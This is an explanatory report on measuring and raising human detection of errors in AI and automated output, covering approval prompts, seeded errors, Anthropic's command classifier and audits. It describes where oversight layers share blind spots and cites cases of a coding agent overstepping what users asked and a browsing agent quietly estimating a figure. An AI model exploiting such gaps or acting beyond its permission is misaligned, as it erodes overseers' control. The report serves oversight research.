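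A judge let some claims of unfair competition and breach of fiduciary duty against Cigna proceed because the company's own rules required a doctor to evaluate whether care was necessary, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). Two named plaintiffs remained after a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of 12 August. Later that month, the two sides were still gathering evidence, and Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages, according to a second *Joint Stipulation* (2026). The court had not yet decided whether the doctors' review was adequate.

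### From a log to a detection rate

To calculate a detection rate from its logs, a company would have to record every action, including those that ran without a prompt. It would also need to record what each prompt covered, since *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes products in which users approve single actions, whole plans or wider access. It would also need the reason for each refusal, because a developer might refuse a safe command for a reason unrelated to any error, such as wanting to take a break.

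The hardest part is finding the errors that reviewers approved. Suppose a company logs 100,000 actions, and reviewers refuse 3,000 of them. Specialists recheck all 3,000 refusals and find that 300 were errors. They also recheck a random sample of 2,000 of the 97,000 approved actions and find 10 errors. Each action in the sample stands for 48.5 approved actions, so about 485 errors escaped, and the estimated detection rate is

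300 / (300 + 485) ≈ 38%.

Because the sample contained only 10 errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 56%. The company could get a more precise estimate for the same effort by sampling more heavily from risky actions, such as deletions, and weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling. It could also plant errors and count how many of them the reviewers catch, but planted errors may be easier or harder to detect than real ones.

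Anthropic already has a small collection of this kind, which it gathered to test its automated check. It contains 52 real cases in which Claude Code tried to go beyond what an employee wanted. In some, the employee refused the action, and in others, someone flagged it afterwards. Anthropic doesn't say how many were in each group. If it did, and if it had collected both kinds equally thoroughly, the share that employees refused would give a rough upper limit on their detection rate. The true rate would be lower because the collection leaves out errors that nobody noticed.

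Companies can also work backwards from known defects. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal by Chan and colleagues for regular retrospectives that record how much human and automated review each defect received, how serious it was, and how long it took to find. These records would have helped He and colleagues interpret the flat revert rate, but they would still be incomplete for recent work because some defects take months to appear.

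Rechecking also has to be more reliable than the original review. A specialist who sees only "python3 setup.py" has no more information than the developer who approved it. The specialist also needs to know which files the command read, changed or deleted, which ordinary approval logs may not record. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that records the changes each command makes, which would at least let an auditor judge a command by its effects.

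## Tests of measures meant to raise detection

Organisations can try to raise detection by redesigning what reviewers see, planting errors among real items, making reviewers commit to an answer before they see the AI's, giving them breaks, or adding a second check. Any test of these measures also has to count false alarms.

### Displays that make errors easier to find

An agent's record of its own steps can be too long for anyone to read carefully. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (February 2026), by researchers at Microsoft Research and the University of Washington, reports three studies of this problem with 12 people each. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that works in a web browser. In one early task, participants asked it how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. In six of the twelve completed attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and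 estimated it, and only three participants noticed.

The researchers then tried three ways of summarising a finished task: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a short text with links to evidence, and a specification listing the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants judged 39% of wrong answers correctly with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. The tasks differed between designs, which may explain part of the gap. The flowchart may also have done worse because it draws attention to the agent's process, which people who accepted a wrong answer often described as reasonable.

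The final study compared the agent's ordinary record with a new interface built around the specification. Participants judged four finished tasks with each display, and half of the agent's answers were wrong. They took an average of 230 seconds to correctly identify a wrong answer with the new interface and 271 seconds with the ordinary record (Hedges' g = −0.65). Accuracy barely changed, rising from 72.9% (35 of 48 judgments) to 77.1% (37 of 48) with the new interface (g = 0.18).

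Judging by the published averages, both of the additional right judgments were about correct answers. Participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the new interface did not raise the detection rate. When they missed an error, they were more confident with the new interface, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6 with the old one (g = 0.85). Green ticks may have contributed, because the interface ticked every requirement the agent had recorded as met, even when the agent was wrong. With so few participants, the size of the difference in confidence is very uncertain, and the time saving could be due to chance.

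*AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulation in AI conversations, cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task independently.

Hossain and colleagues tried to reduce that effort for approval prompts. Their 80 volunteers made 960 decisions, each using one of four screens. The most elaborate screen quoted the user's original restriction and stated the combined effect of the request and the agent's earlier steps, for example that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows. It contained the same facts as the full log but connected them for the reader.

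| Approval screen | Unsafe requests caught | Legitimate requests refused | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45% | 8% | 16 s |
| Exact details of the action | 57% | 10% | 23 s |
| Full log and the user's restriction | 68% | 13% | 39 s |
| Combined consequence | 76% | 14% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Restating the log as a consequence cut unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points, but the plausible range was from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8. The restatement made no difference for violations that depended on a link across several steps. People approved 7 of 30 of those unsafe requests with each screen.

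Volunteers with the consequence screen were better at telling unsafe requests from legitimate ones than those with the short description. Their d′, calculated from the group rates, was about 1.8 instead of 1.3. But they were also more suspicious and refused more legitimate requests. These extra refusals look minor when half of all requests are unsafe, as in the experiment. If the same rates held for 1,000 requests of which 10 were unsafe, the consequence screen would stop about 3 more unsafe requests than the short description and block about 58 more legitimate ones.

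The consequence statements in the experiment were also always correct. In practice, software would have to work them out, and in a separate test it detected 107 of 120 violations. Hossain and colleagues recommend testing whether people notice when a statement is wrong or incomplete.

### Seeded errors

Many airports use threat image projection, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns immediately whether it was planted. The principle is older than airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales trace it to a 1964 remark by the psychologist Donald Broadbent about people monitoring radar and industrial inspectors.

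Planted threats make targets less rare and give screeners feedback they would otherwise hardly ever get, as Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) explain in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* The threshold formula gives a rough estimate of how much rarity could matter. A screener with a d′ of 3 who gives misses and false alarms equal weight would catch about 21% of threats if 0.1% of bags contained one, and about 63% if 2.9% did. False alarms would rise from less than 1 in 10,000 harmless bags to about 4 in 1,000. The 2.9% figure is the rate of planted threats at a European airport studied by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*.

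Planting fake threats works only if they look like real ones. If screeners can tell them apart, real threats are still a rare kind of target, and people miss rare kinds even when other targets are common.

Buser and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million planted threats shown to 728 screeners over four years. They compared the results with those of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who caught more planted threats also did better in the covert tests. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on planted threats had about 1.5 times the odds of catching the real item.

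Planted threats are a useful measure of who detects well, but these records can't show that planting them improves detection, because the study had no comparison group without them. Screeners caught a growing share of planted threats over the four years. They may have become better at finding threats or learned to recognise the images. In an early US test plan, Maguire and Dunn asked whether the method improves and maintains performance. To answer that, researchers would need to compare similar screeners with and without planted threats, using covert tests to measure both groups.

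Scores on planted threats also overstate real detection. Screeners caught 79% of the items in covert tests, a lower rate than for planted threats. Some planted threats are too easy to spot. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 planted images, and the ratings implied that 34% had a visual flaw or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse.

Measuring how well one person detects errors takes many planted errors. Buser and colleagues calculated that an airport needs an average of 214 per screener in half a year before a score is reliable enough to justify consequences such as compulsory retraining. With errors planted in 2.9% of bags, a screener would have to check about 7,400 bags to see that many.

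Researchers studying AI output have mostly used planted errors to measure detection, not to raise it. Dong and colleagues, for example, measured how many false scores experts caught in ratings of teaching videos. The coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues comes closer to testing a way to raise detection, but it had no comparison group without feedback.

In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) propose that AI companies plant flaws throughout their agents' work and count how many get past both automated monitors and people. They report that outside testers have done this for automated monitors, but that no one has published a comparable test of the human reviewers behind them. They expect such tests to overstate detection, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test.

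Planting realistic errors is also hard. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes an attempt to test AI reviewers with 100 errors in psychology papers. The first errors were so basic that the test was too easy. To make good ones, the researchers also had to delete information, such as the sentence explaining how a study calculated its main measure. A company that planted only wrong statements would learn little about how well its reviewers notice omissions.

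### Estimating how many errors escaped

Suppose a company plants 50 errors among a month's AI drafts and its reviewers catch 20. Their detection rate is 40%, with a 95% interval of about 28% to 54%. They also catch 12 real errors. If real errors are as hard to catch as planted ones, the estimated number of real errors is

12 / 0.40 = 30,

so about 18 escaped. With the detection rates at the two ends of the interval, the number that escaped would be about 10 or 31. The uncertainty is really wider than that, because the 12 real catches are also partly a matter of luck.

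The assumption of equal difficulty can matter even more. If reviewers caught 40% of planted errors but only 20% of real ones, there were about 60 real errors and 48 escaped. The company would have underestimated its escaped errors by 30 because the planted errors were easier to catch than real ones. It could check the assumption by having specialists re-examine a sample of approved drafts.

The planted errors also take up reviewers' time, and the company has to make sure that the 30 that reviewers approve never take effect. Anthropic avoided this risk by changing only the text of the prompt. A company that planted errors in a patient's message or a live database would need an equally reliable way to remove them.

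### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

People who have already formed an opinion might be less easily swayed by an AI system's wrong answer. Designers use "cognitive forcing functions" to make users think before they accept an answer, for instance by withholding the AI's answer until users have given their own. According to *AI Watchdog*, these functions reduce automation bias in single decisions more reliably than explanations do. But three versions did not reduce the bias in an experiment where 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

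*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested 214 people who reviewed an AI system's plans for writing tasks. A prompt about the plan's assumptions reduced overreliance most and did not increase mental effort, but participants thought a "what if" prompt was more helpful. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) notes that forcing functions often make a system less usable and less satisfying, which gives people a reason to avoid them.

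In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians who judged a case before seeing the AI's opinion did no better at diagnosis than those who saw it first. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who saw it second scored 82%. That difference could easily be chance, with a plausible range from 1.7 points in favour of judging first to 7.6 points against. On the final diagnosis and next steps, clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher, with a range of about 1 to 16.

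The AI system scored 87% alone, compared with 75% for clinicians using conventional resources, so following its advice was usually a good idea. Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 cases, and a clinician alone is right 75% of the time whether or not the AI is right. On average, the AI would be wrong and the clinician right in 7.5 cases, while the AI would be right and the clinician wrong in 22.5. If judging first made the clinician reject an extra fifth of all advice, the clinician would avoid 1.5 of the AI's errors but reject correct advice in 4.5 cases they would then get wrong, for a net loss of three cases.

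Judging first is therefore more promising when reviewers know more than the AI, or when accepting a wrong answer is much worse than rejecting a right one. It also takes a lot of effort, because the reviewer has to duplicate at least part of the AI's work. A doctor might do that for a difficult diagnosis, but a developer could hardly do it for hundreds of commands a day.

### Breaks and second readers

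CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for airport security, describes a study in which screeners' detection of planted threats began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high. Detection fell by 2% at first, then faster as the shift went on. CASRA adds that breaks usually improve performance in tests of attention. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, screeners moved to a different position about every 20 minutes, but the researchers did not test longer or shorter periods.

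The experiments with AI agents and drafts did not test the effect of breaks either. Breaks would help only with tiredness, not with the habit of expecting prompts to be harmless.

Reducing the number of prompts might help with both. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who becomes more likely to rubber-stamp with each request, and finds that sending every action for approval is less safe than sending fewer. The paper assumes this fatigue rather than measuring it. In Yan's experiment, people who wrote their own rules got about 11 prompts instead of 18 but stopped less of the assistant's overreach. However, even 18 prompts are probably too few to tire anyone, so the experiment barely tests the effect of fatigue.

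A second reader helps only by catching errors that the first one missed. In the coding experiment, 9 of 12 programmers fixed the missing refunds, but only 1 of 12 fixed the timetable defect, an average of 42%. If the two defects had been equally hard, the chance that at least one of two programmers working independently fixed a given defect would have been 66%. At the actual rates, a second programmer would raise the chance of a fix from 75% to 94% for the refunds, but only from 8% to 16% for the timetable, an average of 55%. The average gain would be 13 percentage points instead of 24, because most programmers missed the same defect.

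This calculation assumes that people check just as carefully when they know someone else will check too. They may not, so a trial is still needed. A second reader also adds false alarms. If each reader wrongly rejects 8% of correct items and either can block an item, the pair could reject about 15%.

### An automated first check

Anthropic compared its testers' decisions with those of the automated classifier that blocks risky commands in Claude Code's auto mode. The published totals are enough to calculate how the two sets of decisions overlapped.

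| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier alone stopped 89.0% of the dangerous commands. If the human tester could also have stopped commands, the two together would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, which is only six more out of over a thousand.

The human check adds so little partly because testers rejected few commands overall. But they also did worse on the commands the classifier missed, rejecting 5.2% of them compared with 14.6% of those it blocked. If the testers' catches had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have rejected about 16 of the 116 missed commands instead of 6. This gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Perhaps the commands that got past the classifier also looked less dangerous to people.

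*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues that an AI auditor's errors are largely unrelated to people's lapses of attention. That is plausible when someone looks away at a random moment. But people also miss errors that are hard to recognise, and those may be hard for the auditor too.

The classifier's detection rate also stayed flat as sessions went on, while the testers' rate fell. Its main drawback for users is that it sometimes blocks harmless work. Anthropic didn't report a false alarm rate for this experiment, but in a separate check the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of employees' ordinary actions. When it blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session without progress, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

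### How shared blind spots limit layers

The share of errors that escape two checks is

share the first check misses × share of those that the second also misses.

In Anthropic's experiment this was 11.0% × 94.8%, or 10.4%. The value of the second check therefore depends on how well it catches the errors that remain after the first, rather than errors in general.

Suppose two checks each catch 80% of errors. If their misses are unrelated, only 4% of errors escape both. But if neither check can detect a tenth of all errors, and their other misses are unrelated, about 11% escape. A third check with the same blind spot would reduce that only to about 10%. A person and a classifier share a blind spot if both are given only the command "python3 setup.py" and not the code it runs. Giving one of them access to the file would help more than adding another check limited to the command.

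How many errors automated reviewers catch also depends on how much they can look up. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked AI drafts against companies' financial statements. It caught 32% of faulty drafts when it could look up one line of a statement, 48% with three lines, and all of them with nine. Each level had only 25 faulty drafts, but the trend is clear. The software's owner can pay for more look-ups, and the software doesn't tire as a human reviewer would.

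Putting a classifier before a human reviewer makes the system safer but also makes the remaining errors harder for the person to catch. Suppose 10 of 1,000 actions are dangerous, and the classifier blocks 89% of those and 0.4% of the rest. If a person then reviews everything the classifier allowed, about one action in 900 is dangerous. By the threshold formula, a reviewer with a d′ of 2 who gives misses and false alarms equal weight would catch less than 1% of these dangerous actions, compared with 10% without the classifier.

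The person could instead review only the 13 or so actions that the classifier blocked, about 9 of which are dangerous. They would have far less to read and good reason to be suspicious. But the remaining dangerous action would run unseen, and the reviewer could also wrongly release one that the classifier stopped. If people released blocked commands as often as Anthropic's testers approved them, only 137 of the 1,053 dangerous commands would stay blocked. They would presumably be more careful with a command that came with a warning, but the experiment didn't test this.

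*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates the same choice for a US food assistance programme. It assumes that AI flags 80% of the errors it can detect and that staff correct 80% of those, so 64% are corrected. If the AI instead flags every error of the kinds it can detect, 21 jurisdictions reach the target error rate when staff review only flagged cases, and 27 reach it when staff also give other cases their ordinary review, because staff can find kinds of error that the AI can't. These results are based on assumptions, not observations of staff, but they show why human review can still be useful where people have different information from the AI.

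### Strength of evidence and lasting gains

| Measure | Best evidence | Effect on detection | How long the gain lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| New display for agent records | 12 people, each using both displays (*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*) | None | No gain to last |
| More facts in approval prompts | 20 people per screen (Hossain and colleagues) | From 45% to 68% with a full log | Tested for about 20 minutes |
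| Seeded errors | Four years of airport records without a comparison group (Buser and colleagues) | Unknown | Scores rose for four years, perhaps through familiarity |
| Judging first | Randomised trial of diagnosis (*From Tool to Teammate*) | Not measured; no overall gain in diagnosis | Not tested |
| Breaks | Screening study and attention tests (CASRA) | Probably some gain on long shifts | Not tested with AI output |
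| Second reader | Calculation from the coding experiment | Smaller where readers miss the same errors | Not tested |
| Automated first check | 1,053 dangerous commands (Anthropic) | 89%, compared with 13.6% for people | Steady throughout sessions |

The automated check has by far the largest measured advantage, and the comparison included too many commands for chance to explain it. But the commands were clearly dangerous, and the company that sells the product designed the test. The result is much weaker evidence about errors that depend on what a particular user wanted. The approval-screen experiment gives reasonable evidence that, to catch those errors, people need to see the original instruction and what the agent has already done.

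Only the airport records cover years of work. The airport replaced at least a tenth of its planted images every year, but the detection rate still rose until screeners were catching around 90% of them. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images at that point. A company that planted errors in AI output would probably have to replace them too, because reviewers who see the same false invoice or deleted folder for the third time may remember it rather than detect it.

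## What the evidence implies for sign-off in high-volume workflows

Results from driving studies may not apply to sign-off, although researchers have studied drivers far more thoroughly than people who approve thousands of AI outputs a day. A driver has only seconds to work out what is wrong and act, because the car keeps moving, though an alarm often alerts them. A reviewer checks separate items and can usually leave one waiting, but often has no sign that anything is wrong with it.

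### What carries over from driving

Drivers' takeover times don't apply to reviewers. They measure the time until a driver first steers or brakes, and the nearest equivalent for a reviewer is the click on "approve", which doesn't show whether the reviewer understood the item. A reviewer with 14 seconds per item has about five times the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, but that may not be enough to catch errors, since programmers who spent 6 to 11 minutes on each task still let most silent defects through.

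Drivers who take back control from automation can hold the wheel before they know what is in the next lane. People who approve AI work probably face the same delay, because it comes from working out the situation rather than from physical movement. A developer who returns to an agent after an hour can click "approve" at once but may need minutes to find out what the agent has done. In a queue of unrelated items, the reviewer faces a new situation every time. This is an inference from driving, because the approval experiments mostly used short, self-contained tasks.

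Studies show directly that people depend on alerts. Drivers on Volvo's test track hit an obstacle that triggered no warning, and programmers readily noticed defects that made a test fail but overlooked many that didn't. People also vary widely, both when monitoring passively and when reviewing. A few drivers take much longer than average to respond, and in one study individual radiologists caught between 42% and 92% of missing words. An average detection rate is therefore a poor guide to whether the person who receives the dangerous item will catch it.

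The reviewer's main advantage over the driver is being able to pause, but a full queue takes much of that away. At 14 seconds per item, a reviewer who spends five minutes on one doubtful item uses up the time for about 20 others.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) predicts that approval will become rubber-stamping as volume rises, and notes that monitoring relies on vigilance, which declines over time. On this view, a company that replaces approval prompts with monitoring trades one weakness for another. People can instead set objectives and review only overall performance. This works at any volume, but they discover harm to individuals late.

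### How many errors escape

The number of errors that get past a reviewer is

escaped errors = items × error prevalence × (1 − detection rate).

Suppose one reviewer signs off 2,000 items in an eight-hour day, and 1% of them contain errors. Without breaks, the reviewer has 14.4 seconds per item. If they catch 15% of the 20 errors, they miss 17.

Now suppose an automated filter picks out 100 suspicious items that contain 16 of the 20 errors, and the other 1,900 go through without review. The reviewer has 4.8 minutes for each of the 100. If they catch 75% of the 16 errors, they stop 12 and miss 4. The filter missed another 4, so 8 errors get through in total.

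All these figures are assumptions. The 15% is close to the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers rejected. The 75% is close to the detection rate with the best approval screen in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, where half of the requests were unsafe. Changing the assumptions shows which matter most.

| Arrangement | Time per item | Errors among reviewed items | Detection rate | Errors that escape |
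|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 14.4 s | 20 | 15% | 17 |
| No filter, better detection | 14.4 s | 20 | 40% | 12 |
| Filter | 4.8 min | 16 | 75% | 8 |
| Filter, weaker detection | 4.8 min | 16 | 45% | 12.8 |
| Weaker filter | 4.8 min | 8 | 75% | 14 |
| Filter, no gain in detection | 4.8 min | 16 | 15% | 17.6 |
| No filter, 20 reviewers | 4.8 min | 20 | 75% | 5 |

The filter lets fewer errors through only if the reviewer catches more than 19% of the errors in the shorter queue. If detection stayed at 15%, slightly more errors would escape than without the filter, because nobody would look at the four errors the filter missed.

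There is good reason to expect more than that. The filter raises error prevalence among the reviewed items from 1% to 16%. By the threshold formula, a reviewer with a d′ of 2 who weights misses and false alarms equally would catch 10% of errors at 1% prevalence and 57% at 16%. Catching 75% would require a d′ of about 2.6, which the extra time might provide if the items come with enough information to check them. The errors the filter selects for review may also be easier to recognise, if those it lets through are mainly the hard ones.

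The filter also reduces false alarms. A reviewer who wrongly rejects 8% of correct items would reject about 158 of them a day in the full queue and about 7 in the filtered queue.

Hiring more people is a costly alternative. Twenty reviewers could give every item 4.8 minutes, and if they caught 75% of errors, only 5 would escape. Compared with one reviewer and a filter, the other 19 people would stop three more errors a day, at about 51 hours of work per extra error. Even the 75% catch rate is optimistic, because errors would still make up only 1% of what the reviewers saw.

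A more reliable AI system doesn't necessarily reduce the number of escaped errors either. If the error rate halved but output tripled, the same reviewer would face 30 errors among 6,000 items and have 4.8 seconds to check each item. At 15% detection, between 25 and 26 errors would escape each day instead of 17.

### When checking pays

An employer can compare the cost of a check with the damage it prevents. If a check takes C minutes, catches a share d of errors, and an escaped error costs L minutes to put right, the check pays when

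error prevalence > C / (d × L).

*Counting the Bandages* gives the example of a business brief with nine figures. Looking up each figure takes 3 minutes, so a full check takes 27, and an error that gets through wastes 600 minutes. If the check finds every error, it breaks even when 4.5% of briefs contain one (27 / 600). If it finds only 75% of errors, the break-even point rises to 6%. If it finds every error and each one would otherwise waste 6,000 minutes, the break-even point falls to 0.45%.

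The author set these costs in the instructions to an AI reviewer, rather than measuring them in people at work, and the reviewer then decided how much to check. Its decisions mostly matched what the costs and the stated error rate implied. When that rate was 2%, it looked up nothing in three quarters of its reviews, and at 10% or higher it looked up all nine figures every time.

The AI reviewer followed the stated error rate just as closely when it was false. In 40 reviews, the author told it that 3% of drafts contained an error when 30% did. It looked up nothing in 29 of them, and 22.5% of the final briefs contained a wrong figure. None did when it had the true rate. Using the false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but lost an average of 135 minutes to escaped errors. The result doesn't show how people behave, but an employer who underestimates the error rate and sets quotas accordingly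 would make the same mistake.

At the assumed 1% prevalence, a 27-minute check of every item would take more time than it saved, but the 14.4-second glance might save time overall. It takes a full day, or 480 minutes, to catch 3 errors. That is 160 minutes per error, well below the 600 minutes assumed to be lost to each missed error. A check can therefore be worth the time even if it misses 17 of 20 errors. But if each of the 158 needless rejections took 10 minutes to sort out, the glance would take more time than it saved.

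Partial checks make the choice less stark. *Counting the Bandages* includes a model in which a reviewer searches steadily and takes an average of 5 minutes to find an error if there is one. Catching an error saves 590 minutes, which is the 600 minutes of damage less 10 for the repair. Another minute of searching is worthwhile as long as

chance that an undetected error remains × (1 / 5) × 590 > 1.

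The reviewer should therefore stop when that chance falls to 5 / 590, or about 0.85%. This takes about 16 minutes if 20% of drafts contain an error and about 4 minutes if 2% do, but in both cases 0.85% of drafts still contain an error afterwards. In this model, a more accurate AI system reduces checking time but not the share of drafts that still contain an error, until its error rate falls below 0.85% and checking is no longer worthwhile.

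A reviewer with a quota can't follow this rule, because the quota fixes the review time. At the same search speed, a reviewer would find about 5% of errors in 14.4 seconds and 62% in 4.8 minutes. Both are lower than the detection rates assumed in the daily example, so those rates may be too high. But the 5-minute figure is only an illustration, and some errors take no searching.

All of these calculations treat the harm from an error as known and borne by the employer. But other people often bear that harm, and a patient's death or the loss of a company's only copy of its records can't sensibly be measured in reviewer minutes.

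### Review of food benefits

The same calculation applies to SNAP, the US food assistance programme, where the government sets the price of errors. Under a 2025 law, states with a payment error rate of 6% or higher must pay at least 5% of the programme's benefit costs from October 2027. The error rate is the total amount overpaid or underpaid as a share of all benefits. States can reduce it by having experienced staff check cases before payment, but they don't have enough staff to check every case.

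*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* simulates ways of choosing what to check. In one, a statistical model ranks cases by risk, and staff search the riskiest for errors. In another, an AI system flags specific discrepancies for staff to confirm. In a combined approach, staff check the flags first and then search the riskiest unflagged cases.

Of 27 jurisdictions that started at or above the 6% threshold, the combined approach brought 26 below it, risk ranking brought 25, and AI flags alone brought 19. Where risk ranking and the combined approach both succeeded, risk ranking typically cost about seven times as much. In almost every case, review cost much less than the lowest penalty the state would have faced, so it was clearly worth the money.

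Part of the cost difference follows from the assumptions. The simulation assumes that staff take 5 minutes to check a flag, that 80% of flags are real errors, and that staff correct 80% of those, which works out to 7.8 minutes per corrected error. It assumes that an ordinary check of one part of a case takes 10 minutes and succeeds half the time, which works out to 20 minutes per corrected error even if every case contains one. In a state pilot cited in the study, experienced staff checked two kinds of income in under 5 minutes, while the simulation allows 20 minutes for the same checks. The combined approach was still cheaper in most jurisdictions when the simulation used shorter times, but nobody has measured how well such AI flags work on real cases.

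AI flags alone left Massachusetts above 6% because the system couldn't detect the remaining errors. It can compare a payslip with the wage a caseworker entered, but it can't flag a job the applicant never mentioned.

The penalty also makes the value of catching an error depend on the state's error rate. Correcting a few more errors could save a state just above 6% hundreds of millions of dollars, but it would save a state at 4% nothing in penalties. An uncaught underpayment would cost a household the same amount in either state.

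### Random audits

A random recheck of approved items, which a company can use to estimate its detection rate, can also support a claim that few errors escape. If a share q of approved items contain errors, the chance that n sampled items are all correct is (1 − q)ⁿ. For a clean sample to support the claim that the rate is below q with 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5%, so

n ≥ ln 20 / −ln(1 − q).

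For a rate of 0.5%, the company needs to audit about 598 items and find no errors. This assumes that the auditors catch every error. If they catch only 80% of errors and the true rate is 0.5%, they would find errors in 0.4% of items, and the required sample rises to about 748. The company would need to measure the auditors' detection rate, perhaps by planting errors in their sample as well.

The sample size hardly depends on volume. A company that approves 40,000 items a month needs about the same 598 checks as one that approves 4 million. At 27 minutes each, the checks would take 269 hours, or about 34 working days. That is less than 2% of the time it would take to check all 40,000 items as carefully.

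A process that meets the standard can also fail an audit that allows no errors. In the filtered example, about 0.4% of items contain an escaped error, which is within the 0.5% standard. But a sample of 598 would contain 2.4 errors on average, with only about a 9% chance of containing none. The company would need a true rate of about 0.12% to have an even chance of a clean result. It could instead plan a larger sample that allows for some errors. About 950 items with one error, or 1,260 with two, would support the same claim. It has to choose the size beforehand, because auditors who keep adding items until the result looks good will eventually succeed by luck.

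*Counting the Bandages* applies the same reasoning to when to stop reviewing. Its AI drafter made no natural errors in 140 briefs, which supports an error rate below 2.1%. A full check breaks even at 4.5%, so at the assumed costs the company could have skipped the review. But the briefs came in groups based on the same company filings, so they provided less evidence than 140 independent briefs would have.

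An audit supports a claim only about the kind of work in the sample. If the company switches to a new model or starts using the agent for something else, it needs new evidence. A low overall error rate can also include serious errors. A rate of up to 0.5% means up to 200 errors a month among 40,000 items. If one of them deletes a customer's records, a sample of 598 would probably not include it, which is another reason to sample deletions more heavily.

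### The dispute over required human oversight

Many laws require a person to take part in automated decisions, largely in the hope that the person will catch mistakes. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on human oversight from around the world. Of these, 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress that a person must have discretion, and 7 call for "meaningful" human involvement.

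Green argues first that people can't reliably provide this protection. Organizations can easily satisfy a rule against solely automated decisions by adding someone who approves everything. Letting people overrule the algorithm doesn't help much either, because they often do so for bad reasons. US judges, for example, frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, and were often harsher toward Black defendants than white ones with the same risk score. None of the policies that call for "meaningful" human involvement defines it precisely.

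If everyone wrongly assumes that human oversight works, it makes a flawed system look acceptable and shifts blame to the people who use it. After Detroit police arrested an innocent Black man because of a wrong facial recognition match, the companies behind the software and the police chief all blamed the people who had used it, even though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the people who chose the system more responsible than the officers who relied on it.

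Some guidance treats frequent disagreement with an algorithm as a sign of oversight. Green objects that a system that needs many overrides should be improved or abandoned. Another objection is that a reviewer who felt obliged to reject 5% of 2,000 items and chose them at random would look engaged but stop, on average, one error out of 20.

Human overseers can be worth having even if they catch few errors. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists purposes besides correcting errors, including making a system more resilient, justifying its decisions, protecting the dignity of the people affected, and providing accountability. Someone refused a benefit, for example, may reasonably want a person to answer for the refusal. But a reviewer can hardly explain or take responsibility for a decision after spending 14 seconds on it, and a company that keeps reviewers for accountability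 shouldn't also count them as protection against errors.

Accountability can also turn into scapegoating. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) points out that human-in-the-loop arrangements often fail for reasons outside the person's control, and suggests that the law should assign responsibility according to how each arrangement works. The Tech Policy Press commentary *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* similarly warns that a person can be formally responsible while relying too heavily on the machine.

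Another reply is that people may know things the system doesn't. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) studied workers who screened reports of child neglect and abuse with the help of a risk score. The software had miscalculated some of the score's inputs, but the workers could look up the correct records and take them into account, according to *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*. Green acknowledges that staff overrode many of the errors. They had independent information and the authority to act on it, unlike a reviewer with a one-line prompt and a quota.

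This also limits one of Green's more general arguments, that judging an algorithm's prediction is harder than making one's own. That is plausible for predictions about whether a defendant will reoffend, but less plausible for an AI agent's actions when the reviewer gave the instruction, because the reviewer knows best what they wanted. In Yan's experiment, people with no software background stopped about 60% of unrequested actions in 8 seconds each.

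A third reply is to keep individual approval for high-stakes cases. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends it for decisions that exceed a certain value or affect vulnerable people, with lighter supervision elsewhere. Reviewers would then have more time for each case. But high stakes don't ensure a careful review. The judges in Green's examples were making high-stakes decisions with full authority to disagree, and many still used that authority badly.

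Green and the critics agree more on what to do than on how much people can contribute. Green would allow human oversight but require agencies to publish evidence that it works, and win public approval, before they adopt an algorithm. Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to regulate the whole system of person and machine instead of just adding a person. Under either proposal, an agency would have to know something like its reviewers' detection rate, whereas many of the policies Green examined would only require it to show that it has reviewers.

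### What Article 14 asks

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Oversight has to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable the people assigned to oversee it to:

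- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for malfunctions and unexpected behaviour
- stay aware of automation bias
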